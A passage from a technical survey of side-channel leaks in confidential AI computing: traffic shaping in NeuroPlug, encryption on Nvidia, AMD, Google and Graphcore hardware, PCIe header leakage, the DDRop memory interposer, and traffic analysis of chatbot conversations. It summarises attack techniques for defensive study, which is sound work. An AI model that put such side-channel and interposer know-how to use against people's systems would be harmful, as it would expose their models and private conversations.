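Shrivastava and Sarangi's general argument against noise is sound, but it doesn't apply to a constant rate. A shaper like the one in *SESAME* adds just enough dummies to make every run look the same, so averaging many recordings gives the same flat line. *SESAME* isn't among the defences they compare. Their argument does apply to a random delay at the end of each run, so such a delay would be a poor substitute for padding to a few permitted times.

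*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the timing of some transfers in Nvidia's confidential computing mode depends on their size. The paper recommends either handling all such transfers in constant time or adding statistical noise. Constant time is the better choice if an attacker can watch the same transfer repeatedly, because the attacker could average out the noise.

### NeuroPlug's answer

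Shrivastava and Sarangi propose scaling the volume of traffic as well as adding to it. The chip compresses its data before writing it, so the attacker measures *Y* = *CX* + *N*, where *X* is the original volume, *C* is the fraction that remains after compression, and *N* is the volume added. *C* depends on the layer and the input, so the chip's designers don't know it and can't leak it.

Suppose the attacker measures 50,000 bytes and knows that at most 8,000 of them are noise. With noise alone, the true size is between 42,000 and 50,000 bytes. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that compression shrinks data by a factor of 1.5 to 40. If the data is also compressed, the true size could be anywhere from 63,000 bytes (42,000 × 1.5) to 2 million bytes (50,000 × 40).

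NeuroPlug packs compressed tiles into 60 kB bins, leaves some space empty as noise, and always reads or writes a whole bin. The chip spends the same time on every bin, long enough to process the most tiles a bin may hold. The noise settings are part of the encrypted model, so the owner can change them if they leak. NeuroPlug also adds dummy data to the first layer before compression, because an attacker who chose the input could otherwise guess how well it compresses.

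The chip processes the tiles in a fixed order and, in the simplest case, reads each one only once. If neither the inputs nor the weights fit on the chip, it has to read the weights several times, and the number of repeats would reveal the input's size. NeuroPlug therefore stores several copies of the weights one after another, so that a repeated read looks like a read of new data.

Within a run, NeuroPlug's traffic resembles constant-rate shaping because equal-sized bins arrive at equal intervals. But NeuroPlug is also designed to disguise the number of bins, which an observer can infer from the running time under *SESAME*'s shaper.

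Shrivastava and Sarangi measure security by how many guesses an attacker would need to find the size of every layer. The attacker ranks all plausible sizes for each layer from most to least likely, and the rank of the true size is the number of guesses for that layer. Multiplying these numbers across layers gives about 10²⁶ combinations for AlexNet, 10⁷⁰ for VGG-16 and 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18. For VGG-16 with the same noise but no compression, the number is only 10²⁶.

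These numbers are too optimistic. Multiplying treats the layers as independent, but each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input, and designers tend to repeat blocks. For SqueezeNet, assuming that all the blocks were alike reduced 329 candidates to nine. The ResNet-18 figure also averages about 80 billion guesses for each of its 18 layers, far more than the number of values in any layer. An attacker who suspects a well-known network would try it first.

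Other tests give a more modest picture. This table shows how strongly the observed traffic was related to the secret layer sizes, with a random source for comparison:

| Defence | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.959 | 0.898 |
| DNNCloak | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.243 | 0.436 |
| Random source | 0.211 | 0.234 |

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, including relationships that correlation misses. NeuroPlug is clearly better than the two older schemes, but its mutual information is almost twice that of the random source. Fisher information is little help here because, by that measure, the random source leaks more than NeuroPlug.

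NeuroPlug was 15.48% faster than DNNCloak, and Shrivastava and Sarangi report only a minimal slowdown compared with an unprotected accelerator that didn't compress its data. With pruning and compression but no protection, that accelerator ran 2.52 times as fast. NeuroPlug loses most or all of that gain, so hiding the traffic makes computation take about 2.5 times as long as on an accelerator that already compresses its data. The extra circuits take up about 1.6 mm², or 29% of the area of their example accelerator.

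All the speed results come from simulations of three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. Shrivastava and Sarangi say that the design would also work for transformers but don't give results for any. They test NeuroPlug against an attacker who can read the addresses, which is a stricter test than the one for *SESAME*. This attacker can still tell that a network has skip connections (bypass paths), but their starting points are hard to find.

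A more basic problem is that compression makes the traffic depend on the user's input. NeuroPlug's protection for the model could therefore weaken its protection for users. The constant part of the noise doesn't help here, because it cancels out when the attacker compares two inputs:

*Y*₁ − *Y*₂ = (*C*₁ − *C*₂) · *X*

The random part remains, and whole bins hide small differences. Shrivastava and Sarangi tested the design with 2,048 traces from HuffDuff's chosen inputs and found that the traffic revealed little about the filter sizes. They did not test whether the traffic could reveal what was in a user's picture, as Wu and colleagues had shown for other compressed traffic.

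### Shaping the response time

Two designs from November 2026 instead control when a language-model service sends its answer. Many services keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them if another prompt begins the same way. The second answer then starts sooner, so an attacker can test guesses about what someone else has asked.

*Isonomy* (2026) describes a system that still reuses the results but delays the answer. It releases the answer when it estimates the request would have finished if it could have reused only results from its own group of users. This hides the saving from the sender, but the saved work may also free the hardware for other people's requests, which then finish sooner. *Isonomy* gives an upper limit on this indirect leak. The difference that reuse makes to other requests can't exceed the effect of adding the request with reuse plus the effect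 of adding it without reuse.

*Mirage* (2026) saves more time by delaying answers only when it detects active probing. Ordinary requests have just a small constant overhead. During an attack, it holds each answer until a target time that increases with the prompt's length, which hides the reuse but still leaks the length.

Neither design shapes memory traffic. When a service reuses earlier results, the accelerator doesn't recompute them, and a hypervisor that counts bytes could detect the difference even if the service delays its answer. Delaying answers only during an attack wouldn't work against that hypervisor, because it sends no requests that could reveal the attack.

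## Which protections do commercial accelerators have?

Nvidia, AMD and Google all advertise confidential computing, their name for running AI work inside a TEE. They describe encrypted links and access controls, but none appears to offer address encryption or traffic shaping. Nvidia's largest GPUs seem to protect even the data in memory with a sealed package rather than encryption.

| Product | Data in the accelerator's memory | Link to the host | Links between accelerators | Memory addresses | Traffic shape |
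|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Unencrypted, inside the package | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Inside the package | Visible on the links |
| Nvidia B200 | Inside the package, probably unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the package | Visible on the links |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted, outside the package | Encrypted | One GPU per customer machine | Probably readable | Visible on the links and at the memory |
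| AMD MI350 series | Inside the package, encryption unclear | Unclear | Encrypted | Inside the package | No shaping announced |
| Google Ironwood | Inside the package, encryption unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Inside the package | No shaping announced |
| Google TPU 8tx | "Protected", method unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No shaping announced |
| Graphcore GC200 (experimental) | Unencrypted, on the chip itself | Encrypted | Unencrypted | On the chip itself | Fixed by the compiler, visible on the links |

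### How Nvidia protects the links

Nvidia's confidential mode needs a host processor with its own TEE, either Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on that processor, and no other customer shares its GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how data gets from the virtual machine to the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory, so software encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, a part of host memory that anyone controlling the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks its tag, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. Every message gets a new number, as in counter mode, so a replayed message fails the tag check.

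A hypervisor can still see when data arrives in the bounce buffer and how much. The addresses on the link to the GPU reveal little to it, because they point to the buffer, not the data's final location. If the whole model fits in the GPU's memory, its weights cross the link only once, when the program loads them. This transfer reveals the model's approximate size, but the layer-by-layer traffic that Banerjee and colleagues measured stays inside the GPU's package.

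Commands leak a little more information. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined an H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and found that the driver encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable, so the host can follow each command's progress. The paper could not examine how the GPU receives its kernels, because that part of Nvidia's software is closed-source. This gap matters because DeepSniffer relied on messages that show when each kernel starts and ends.

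Nvidia has removed another of DeepSniffer's sources, the GPU's performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that these could reveal what a GPU is doing, so the full confidential mode turns them off. A developer mode leaves them on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to the release notes for Nvidia's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). The GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the share returning a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode, which still left 1,042 locations. No public document explains what they contain, so outsiders can't rule out that some of them reflect the GPU's activity.

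Whether the links between GPUs are encrypted depends on the generation. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, because encryption would slow it down too much. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink in dedicated circuits at close to full speed, according to an answer in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Software support came later. In August 2025 the white paper described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs, but that month's release notes limited it to one per virtual machine. Nvidia now lists support for eight on its B200 and B300 systems, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the mode to a whole rack of Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell.

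Links between GPUs matter more as models grow, because a language model too big for one GPU has to pass intermediate results between several, often within every layer. NVLink encryption hides those results, but not the timing or volume of the transfers. An observer on the links might infer layer boundaries from that timing and volume, even without seeing the memory traffic.

### Off-chip but inside the package

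Most large data-centre accelerators stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the processor's package. Google's Ironwood TPU has eight HBM stacks. Together they hold 192 GB and deliver 7.3 TB per second, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). This memory is off-chip because it sits on separate pieces of silicon, but its wires never reach the circuit board.

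A sealed package protects more than encryption does against an attacker with a probe, because it hides the addresses, volume and timing of memory requests as well as the data. It also prevents the attacker from putting old data back, so the memory doesn't need version numbers or hash trees to ensure freshness. But it doesn't stop leaks through counters on the chip or another customer's timing measurements, and anyone who did get inside the package could read the data.

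The difficulty of such an attack depends on engineering rather than mathematics. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes dense wiring and protective layers that make a modern GPU difficult to open and likely to be destroyed in the attempt. These obstacles are a good reason to expect few such attacks, but they offer a weaker guarantee than a 256-bit key and could become easier to overcome as laboratory equipment improves.

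To stop software attackers, the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected region of GPU memory, whether or not the data there is encrypted. *CloakLM* explains that Hopper and Blackwell keep the weights in HBM as plaintext and use this access control to restrict who can read them.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also reports that the H100's HBM is unencrypted, but says that its successor, the B100, introduces HBM encryption. The paper could not test this because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says data is protected in GPU memory, which could mean either encryption or access control.

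The release notes fit *CloakLM*'s account better. In them, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with memory outside its package, encrypts its traffic with that memory. The entry for the B200 has no such statement. An omission is weak evidence, but the difference makes sense if NVIDIA encrypts only the wires that a probe could reach.

*CloakLM* gives another reason for leaving HBM unencrypted: encrypting every access would impose a prohibitive overhead. Each AES pad covers 16 bytes, so keeping up with Ironwood's HBM bandwidth of 7.3 TB/s would take about 456 billion pads per second. That would require about 456 circuits, each producing one pad per nanosecond, while a 32 GB/s link to the host would require two.

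"Prohibitive" probably overstates the overhead of encryption, however. In the simulations by Hua and colleagues, encryption and integrity checking together slowed neural networks by about 4%, and the RTX PRO 6000, a commercial GPU, encrypts its memory traffic. Neither example establishes how much overhead encryption would add at HBM speeds. Still, a vendor that already trusts the package has little reason to devote circuits and power to encryption.

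The RTX PRO 6000 is also the product to which attacks on readable addresses apply most directly. Its memory traffic crosses exposed wires, and the release notes mention encryption of that traffic but not of addresses. Ordinary memory chips can't decrypt an address, so the addresses are probably readable. An attacker who tapped the wires could look for the read-after-write dependencies that reveal layers on simpler accelerators, although the GPU's caches would hide some of them. Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with this GPU, which makes it a realistic target.

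### What AMD and Google have announced

AMD's public material on accelerators is less detailed than Nvidia's. AMD (2025) advertises that its MI350 GPUs allow only trusted firmware, prove their identity and encrypt high-speed communication between GPUs. For the MI350P, AMD recommends a host with an EPYC processor and AMD SEV. These short product brochures don't establish whether the GPUs encrypt HBM or how they protect the link to the host.

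The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) describes a Google service that runs the company's models on Trillium TPUs and uses an AMD-based TEE to encrypt memory and isolate it from the host. The TEE belongs to the AMD processor, so its memory encryption doesn't show that the TPUs encrypt their own HBM. Ironwood, the next TPU generation, added a built-in root of trust (the component used to verify the chip's identity and firmware), secure start-up and secure debugging. These features control which software runs and who can inspect the chip.

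On 9 November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a TPU for confidential work. *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) reports that it uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t training chip and protects data and weights while the chip processes them, with almost no loss of speed. If the silicon is identical, any memory-encryption circuits must already be in the TPU 8t. If it has none, the protection must come from access control, firmware and the host.

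The host is an AMD EPYC processor instead of Google's own Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) suggests that Google chose EPYC because the company's audited confidential-computing software runs only on x86, the processor family that includes EPYC. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed the TPU 8tx as "Coming soon", so outside researchers have had no chance to test these claims.

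### What PCIe link encryption leaves readable

The bounce buffer adds delay because software has to encrypt the data and copy it twice. A newer standard called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves the encryption into the hardware at each end of the PCIe link. CXL, a related connection that lets processors and devices share memory, has its own form of IDE.

A PCIe packet carries a header, which contains its type, length and address, and usually some data. IDE encrypts the data and adds a tag that detects changes, but by default the header remains readable. Version 6.0 of PCIe added an option called partial header encryption, specifically to counter side channels. Chhabriya (2024), in *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*, lists four settings, each of which hides more of the lower part of the address. The last column follows from the number of hidden bits:

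| Setting | Address bits that it encrypts | What an observer still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | The full address |
| 1 | 2 to 17 | Which 256 KB region |
| 2 | 2 to 25 | Which 64 MB region |
| 3 | 2 to 33 | Which 16 GB region |
| 4 | 2 to 41 | Which 4 TB region |

AlexNet's third layer has 884,736 weights. At one byte each, they would span four or five regions under the weakest setting, so an observer could still estimate the layer's size. Under the second setting, all 62 million of the network's weights would fit in one or two regions. On most servers, the strongest setting would hide nearly everything about the weights' location.

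The option also encrypts the fields that mark which bytes are used at the start and end of a request. It leaves the packet's type, length and any other fields the hardware needs for delivery unencrypted. An observer can therefore add up the packet lengths and record when the packets pass, which is all a bandwidth attack requires.

The standard leaves part of the header unencrypted because a packet may pass through several switches, and each needs routing information to forward it. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that IDE can protect a packet across switches without giving them the key, so a malicious switch can copy the ciphertext but not read it. According to Cadence, each packet also has a readable prefix that identifies its encrypted stream and set of keys. If different devices use different streams, an observer can sort the traffic by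 device.

Most of these protections have yet to reach customers. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support PCIe link encryption (IDE). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for IDE in February 2026. Synopsys offers partial header encryption in its PCIe 7.0 designs, but chipmakers that buy the designs still have to turn it on.

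The IDE standard also has three weaknesses, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. An attacker who can inject or reorder packets on the link could use them to make a receiver accept stale or incorrect data. The standards body behind PCIe has drafted a correction for the reordering problem.

### Graphcore kept the memory on the chip

An experimental design from Microsoft and Graphcore avoids off-chip memory traffic almost entirely. Graphcore's GC200 chip has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, totaling about 900 MB. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes extensions to the chip, called ITX, that encrypt everything it exchanges with the host, so code and data are readable only inside the chip.

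During a calculation, every core reads its own memory in a fixed time, so the chip needs no caches whose behaviour could leak information. One customer has the entire chip, so there are no co-tenants. The compiler schedules every transfer in advance, including those to and from host memory. Someone watching the link could learn the program's schedule, but it wouldn't change with the values in a user's data.

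Vaswani and colleagues aim to protect against attacks based on memory access patterns, which is rare for a commercial chip, but they exclude timing attacks in general. An observer could still measure how long the chip computes between transfers and how much data it sends in each one.

The extensions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5% on a development board. Unlike Nvidia's mode, they don't require the host processor to have a TEE. But the prototype leaves the links between chips unencrypted, so its security depends on nobody tapping them.

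That limitation would be serious for a large model. The 12.5 GB of weights that one TPU v4 holds in the earlier example would need at least 14 of Graphcore's chips, and the full 200-billion-weight model would need 445. Some of the traffic that an ordinary accelerator sends to its memory would then travel over the links between chips. The team says future versions could encrypt those links.

### A $159 attack on the host's memory

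Nvidia and Google pair their sealed accelerators with host processors that use ordinary memory modules. An attacker can put an interposer under such a module, as Lee, Jung and colleagues did in 2019, using a signal analyser that cost $6,500 a month to rent. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed an interposer that works with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Its parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly.

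Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic. They needed bulky laboratory equipment and forced the memory to run more slowly, which the owner might notice. DDRop runs at full speed and drops selected writes, so later reads return the old contents, which decrypt normally.

The attack targets Intel TDX, Intel's Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV. All three encrypt memory without guaranteeing freshness, so the processor can't tell that a write never arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two serious consequences on TDX:

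- Under the default integrity setting, an attacker can switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success.
- An attacker can forge the attestation of a virtual machine that they control, so that a machine with a backdoor looks like a trusted one. TDX's stronger integrity setting doesn't prevent this.

DDRop attacks processors and does not use traffic patterns, so it does not show whether someone could recover a model's structure from an accelerator's memory traffic. Hiding addresses or adding dummy requests would not make up for the missing freshness guarantee.

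The security of the host's memory still matters to anyone who uses a confidential GPU, because the protected virtual machine holds the customer's data before it reaches the GPU, along with the keys for the link between them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that compromising this virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well. An attacker who can read the host's memory does not need to open the GPU's package. Google's TPU 8tx also relies on a processor from a family that DDRop targets, but the two demonstrations above were on Intel hardware, and nobody has yet shown an attack on the TPU.

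Physical attacks are realistic in this setting because the attacker needs only one short visit to install the interposer and can do everything else through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get access through a dishonest data-centre employee, tampering during delivery, or legal compulsion. Dishonest employees are an especially serious concern for customers who use a TEE to keep secrets from the cloud provider, since the provider's staff can reach the machines.

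Google uses tamper-resistant security chips and custom circuit boards, which Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes as protection against physical attacks. Such measures help against outsiders and individual employees, but customers have to trust the provider to apply them. Devices in customers' homes or cars also lack the protection of a guarded building.

### What the vendors exclude

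Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" within the scope of Nvidia's confidential mode and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside it. Their stated goal for basic attacks is that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory can't leak data or code. DDRop, a cheap interposer on DDR memory, leads to such a leak of customer data on a TDX host, through a weakness in Intel's technology rather than Nvidia's.

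Nvidia also excludes denial of service, because whoever runs the host can cut the power or disconnect the network, and encryption on the GPU can't stop them. The GPU destroys its keys when it resets, so an interruption shouldn't reveal any data.

Vaswani and colleagues describe timing, power analysis and physical probes on the chip as "generally out of scope". They assume that nobody can extract secrets from inside the package, much as Nvidia does for HBM. They trust the links between chips because implementation constraints, which they don't specify, kept them from encrypting those links in the prototype.

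Nvidia defends against side channels by switching off performance counters and restricting the management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to maintain a server. These measures prevent the host from querying the GPU about its activity, but they don't stop it from timing the encrypted messages that pass through host memory.

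## Why does encrypting contents not hide how they are used?

Cryptographers judge a cipher by a test in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to guess which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even after seeing encryptions of many other messages. But the standard test requires the two messages to be the same length.

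LibreTexts' *CPA Security and Variable-Length Plaintexts* explains why the two messages must be the same length. One common way of using AES turns a one-block message into two blocks of ciphertext and a two-block message into three, so an attacker who could submit one of each would win every time by counting blocks. The restriction excludes such pairs, so passing the test means that ciphertexts hide everything about a message except its length. According to *Hiding the Lengths of Encrypted Messages via Gaussian Padding* (Degabriele, 2021), almost all definitions of secure encryption have a similar restriction because theorists regard hiding length as hopeless.

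The test also ignores the number, timing and destination of messages. The attacker in the test chooses how many messages to encrypt, so their number can't reveal a secret. On an accelerator, that number depends on the secret model, so the number of 64-byte blocks can reveal the size of a layer even if the encryption of every block passes the test.

### Stating exactly what leaks

Another kind of definition starts from a list of what the observer may learn. It is standard for searchable encryption, which lets a server search a customer's files without decrypting them. *Structured Encryption and Controlled Disclosure* (Chase and Kamara, 2011) generalised searchable encryption to other kinds of data, such as social networks.

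Boldyreva, Gui and Warinschi (2024), in *Understanding Leakage in Searchable Encryption*, describe the definition as a comparison between two worlds. In the real world, the attacker watches the actual system. In the ideal world, the attacker watches the output of a simulator, a program that knows only a stated summary of the secret. This summary is called the leakage function, *L*. If *s* is the secret, the system is secure when no realistic attacker can tell these two apart:

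what the observer sees when the secret is *s*  ≈  Simulator(*L*(*s*))

The observer then learns nothing beyond *L*(*s*), because anyone who knew *L*(*s*) could have produced an equally convincing recording without access to the machine.

For an accelerator that encrypts only its data, the simulator needs a list of every request's address, type, size and time. It fills in random bytes for the data, and counter mode ensures that nobody can tell the difference. Stronger protection shortens the list:

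| Protection | What the simulator has to know |
|---|---|
| Deterministic data encryption | Address, type, size and time of every request, and which writes restore a value that the same address held before |
| Counter-mode data encryption | Address, type, size and time of every request |
| Data and address encryption | Size and time of every request, and its type unless the design hides it |
| ORAM | Number of accesses and the time of each |
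| Constant-rate traffic with encrypted data and addresses | The rate and the total running time |
| The same, with one rate and one running time for every model | Nothing about the secret |

ORAM and address encryption have similar leakage functions, but only ORAM also protects against the memory itself.

The ORAM entry depends on a stricter definition than the usual one, which permits the deliberately absurd design described earlier that leaks a whole access pattern through its length. *Flat ORAM* (Haider and van Dijk, 2017) requires that, for any two programs and any number *n*, the first *n* visible accesses have the same probability distribution. The absurd design does not meet this definition because its first few accesses already show the pattern.

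None of these definitions establishes whether the permitted leakage is harmful. Boldyreva and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a searchable encryption scheme that its designers had proved secure in this sense. Attackers with a rough idea of the likely data and queries still identified 23% of queries to a collection of 30,109 emails, after only 500 queries.

### Two models behind perfect encryption

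Suppose a customer runs either model A or model B, and an observer knows both designs. Each has two layers, and the chip pauses to compute after loading the first layer. The encryption is perfect, so every block and every address looks like a fresh string of random bits. Model C is included for comparison.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in first layer | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Blocks in second layer | 2 | 4 | 4 |
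| Unshaped traffic | 6, pause, 2 | 4, pause, 4 | 6, pause, 4 |
| One request per interval | 8 intervals | 8 intervals | 10 intervals |
| Same, padded to ten intervals | 10 intervals | 10 intervals | 10 intervals |

Without traffic shaping, the observer can tell model A from model B every time by counting the traffic in the first burst. A stronger cipher wouldn't help, because the cipher is already perfect. If traffic flows at a constant rate, A and B look identical and the observer can only guess between them. The observer can still identify model C, which runs for two more intervals, unless the owner pads all three runs to ten intervals.

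Equal traces are therefore necessary and sufficient for hiding which model is running, provided nothing else is visible. An observer can use any difference between traces to tell models apart, but when the traces are equal, the observer receives the same trace and random-looking bits whichever model is running. With a real cipher, the attacker also has a negligible chance of breaking the encryption. The proviso is hard to meet, because power draw or a message to the host processor would count as part of the trace.

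When traces vary at random, two models are indistinguishable only if their traces have the same probability distribution. The statistical distance *D* between the two distributions is half the sum, over all possible traces, of the absolute difference between each trace's probabilities under the two models. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the best possible observer correctly identifies the model from a trace with probability ½ + *D*/2.

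If the owner adds zero to three dummy blocks to the first burst, each number equally likely, an observer sees 6 to 9 blocks from model A and 4 to 7 from model B. Half of each range overlaps with the other, so *D* is ½ and an observer who sees only this burst is right 75% of the time. Any burst outside the overlap identifies the model, so after ten runs with fresh noise the observer is right 99.95% of the time.

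Degabriele shows that padding with every length equally likely, as in this example, is nearly the best choice if the attacker sees one message and among the worst if the attacker sees many. If padding lengths follow a bell curve instead, the padded sizes of different messages overlap more, so the attacker takes longer to become certain. In one test, the attacker tried to extract a secret from the sizes of compressed messages, and both kinds of padding added an average of 200 bytes per message. The attack always succeeded after 76,883 messages when all lengths were equally likely, but only 0.26% of the time after 7.68 million messages with the bell curve.

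That result doesn't apply to bandwidth traces. Degabriele warns that padding individual messages does little against an observer who also uses their total volume and timing.

### A secret exponent from the order of writes

Much of public-key cryptography involves raising a number *g* to a secret power *k*. A simple method works through the binary digits of *k* and does an extra multiplication for every 1, which shows up in the computer's timing and power draw. The Montgomery ladder avoids this by doing one multiplication and then one squaring for every digit. It keeps two numbers, *R*₀ and *R*₁, and the digit determines which one it updates first. For *k* = 5, or 101 in binary, starting with *R*₀ = 1 and *R*₁ = *g*:

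| Digit | First write | Second write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *R*₀ = *g* | *R*₁ = *g*² |
| 0 | *R*₁ = *g*³ | *R*₀ = *g*² |
| 1 | *R*₀ = *g*⁵ | *R*₁ = *g*⁶ |

Someone who knows only the order of the writes can read off the digits: *R*₀ first means 1, and *R*₁ first means 0.

John, Haider and colleagues (2017), in *Connecting the Dots*, recovered all 512 digits of a secret exponent this way in an average of 3 minutes and 34 seconds. They plugged an adapter into a desktop computer, used it to copy parts of the memory repeatedly and looked for places that had changed. Most of the time went into finding the right 4 KB page in 16 GB of memory, and recovering the exponent then took 3.6 seconds.

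The test conditions favoured the attack. The victim ran the researchers' own program, repeatedly used the same exponent, and never moved its data. The processor's caches also passed every write straight to memory, which modern caches usually don't. The threat model assumes encrypted memory, but the paper mentions no encryption on the test machine. This matters little for the principle, because the attack only detects changes in memory, and a new ciphertext is also a change.

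Address encryption would completely close this leak to an observer on the wires. Every digit would produce two writes, one after a multiplication and one after a squaring, so all 512-digit exponents would have the same trace. Address encryption protects a neural network less because its layers still differ in how much data they transfer.

Encrypting addresses on the wires wouldn't stop a device that copies the memory itself. John and colleagues suggest an oblivious RAM (ORAM) that hides only writes, since reads don't change the memory and so don't show up in a copy. Haider and van Dijk built one that made memory-intensive programs take three times as long in one set of tests and 1.6 times as long in another.

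### Which page someone is reading

HTTPS encrypts a web page but leaves the size, timing and order of the packets visible. An observer can often identify the website too, so the remaining secret is which of its pages someone is reading. In *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 100 pages each from Amazon, the BBC, Reddit, Udemy and Wikipedia. They recorded each page 500 times and trained five kinds of classifier to recognise the pages.

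On every site, several classifiers reached an F1 score of at least 0.9. This score combines precision and recall, and random guessing would give about 0.01. Images helped greatly to identify the pages. On Amazon, for example, the pages differed in the number, size and timing of their image requests.

LibreTexts describes a similar leak in online maps. Every map tile has the same number of pixels, but some compress better than others, so the sizes of the encrypted tiles can identify the region on the screen. An accelerator that compresses zeros leaks information for the same reason.

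The web results are close to a best case for the attacker, because the attacker knew all 100 candidate pages and Cebere and colleagues replayed stored copies instead of visiting live sites. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, found that many attacks with over 90% accuracy in controlled tests were much less accurate under realistic conditions, such as several open tabs. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) lists other conditions that researchers often assume in laboratory tests, including a clear start and end to each page.

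An accelerator running one model at a time comes closer to laboratory conditions than a person browsing the web does, because it repeats the same work on known hardware. But the attacker still has to find the boundaries, which was the hardest step in the bandwidth attack on deep ResNets.

Cebere and colleagues divide defences into those that make all pages look alike and those that make each visit look different. When the browser applied the defences, on four of the five sites the strongest attackers couldn't narrow the choice to fewer than 26 of the 100 pages. With well-placed defences on the servers, they couldn't get below 63 on any site. Perfect uniformity may be too strict a goal. *On Fingerprinting Attacks and Length-Hiding Encryption* (Gellert, Jager and colleagues, 2021) argues that useful padding seems impractical only because earlier work required any two messages to be indistinguishable.

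### What someone is asking a chatbot

Chatbots usually send an answer a token or a few tokens at a time, so the user can start reading immediately. The encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each piece, so subtracting that constant from the piece's encrypted size gives the length of its text. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

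McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could spot one topic among many. They sent 28 commercial language models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

A classifier scores 100% only if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above every conversation about something else. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its table shows 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. Packet sizes were usually a stronger clue than timing. For Mistral's large model, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

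McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well the attack would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 models, an attacker could catch a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. This projection is fragile. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, and a single false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100% to about 4.5%.

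Providers responded with random padding. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's announcement of the attack, reports that OpenAI and then Microsoft's Azure added a field called "obfuscation", which contains random text of varying length. Mistral added a similar field called "p", and xAI also deployed protection. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of padding and simulated two alternatives:

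| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups helps because each packet then reveals only their combined length, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains. The table shows results for a model on which the defences worked unusually poorly, and grouping worked much better for most of the other models.

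Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical, despite the score of 92.9%. The same model scored 93.4% in the first round of tests, yet its projected precision there was only 2.3% for an attacker trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations. That figure is as unreliable as the 100% ones, because a single false alarm could also account for it. A larger test would be needed to establish how much protection the padding gives.

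By September 2026, researchers had extended the method to other secrets. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models on their own server. A classifier identified the model from the packets alone with 97.7% accuracy. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7% accuracy, where guessing would get about 17%. As in the web tests, the attacker could train on recordings of every model and category the classifier had to recognize.

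### When the pattern gives nothing away

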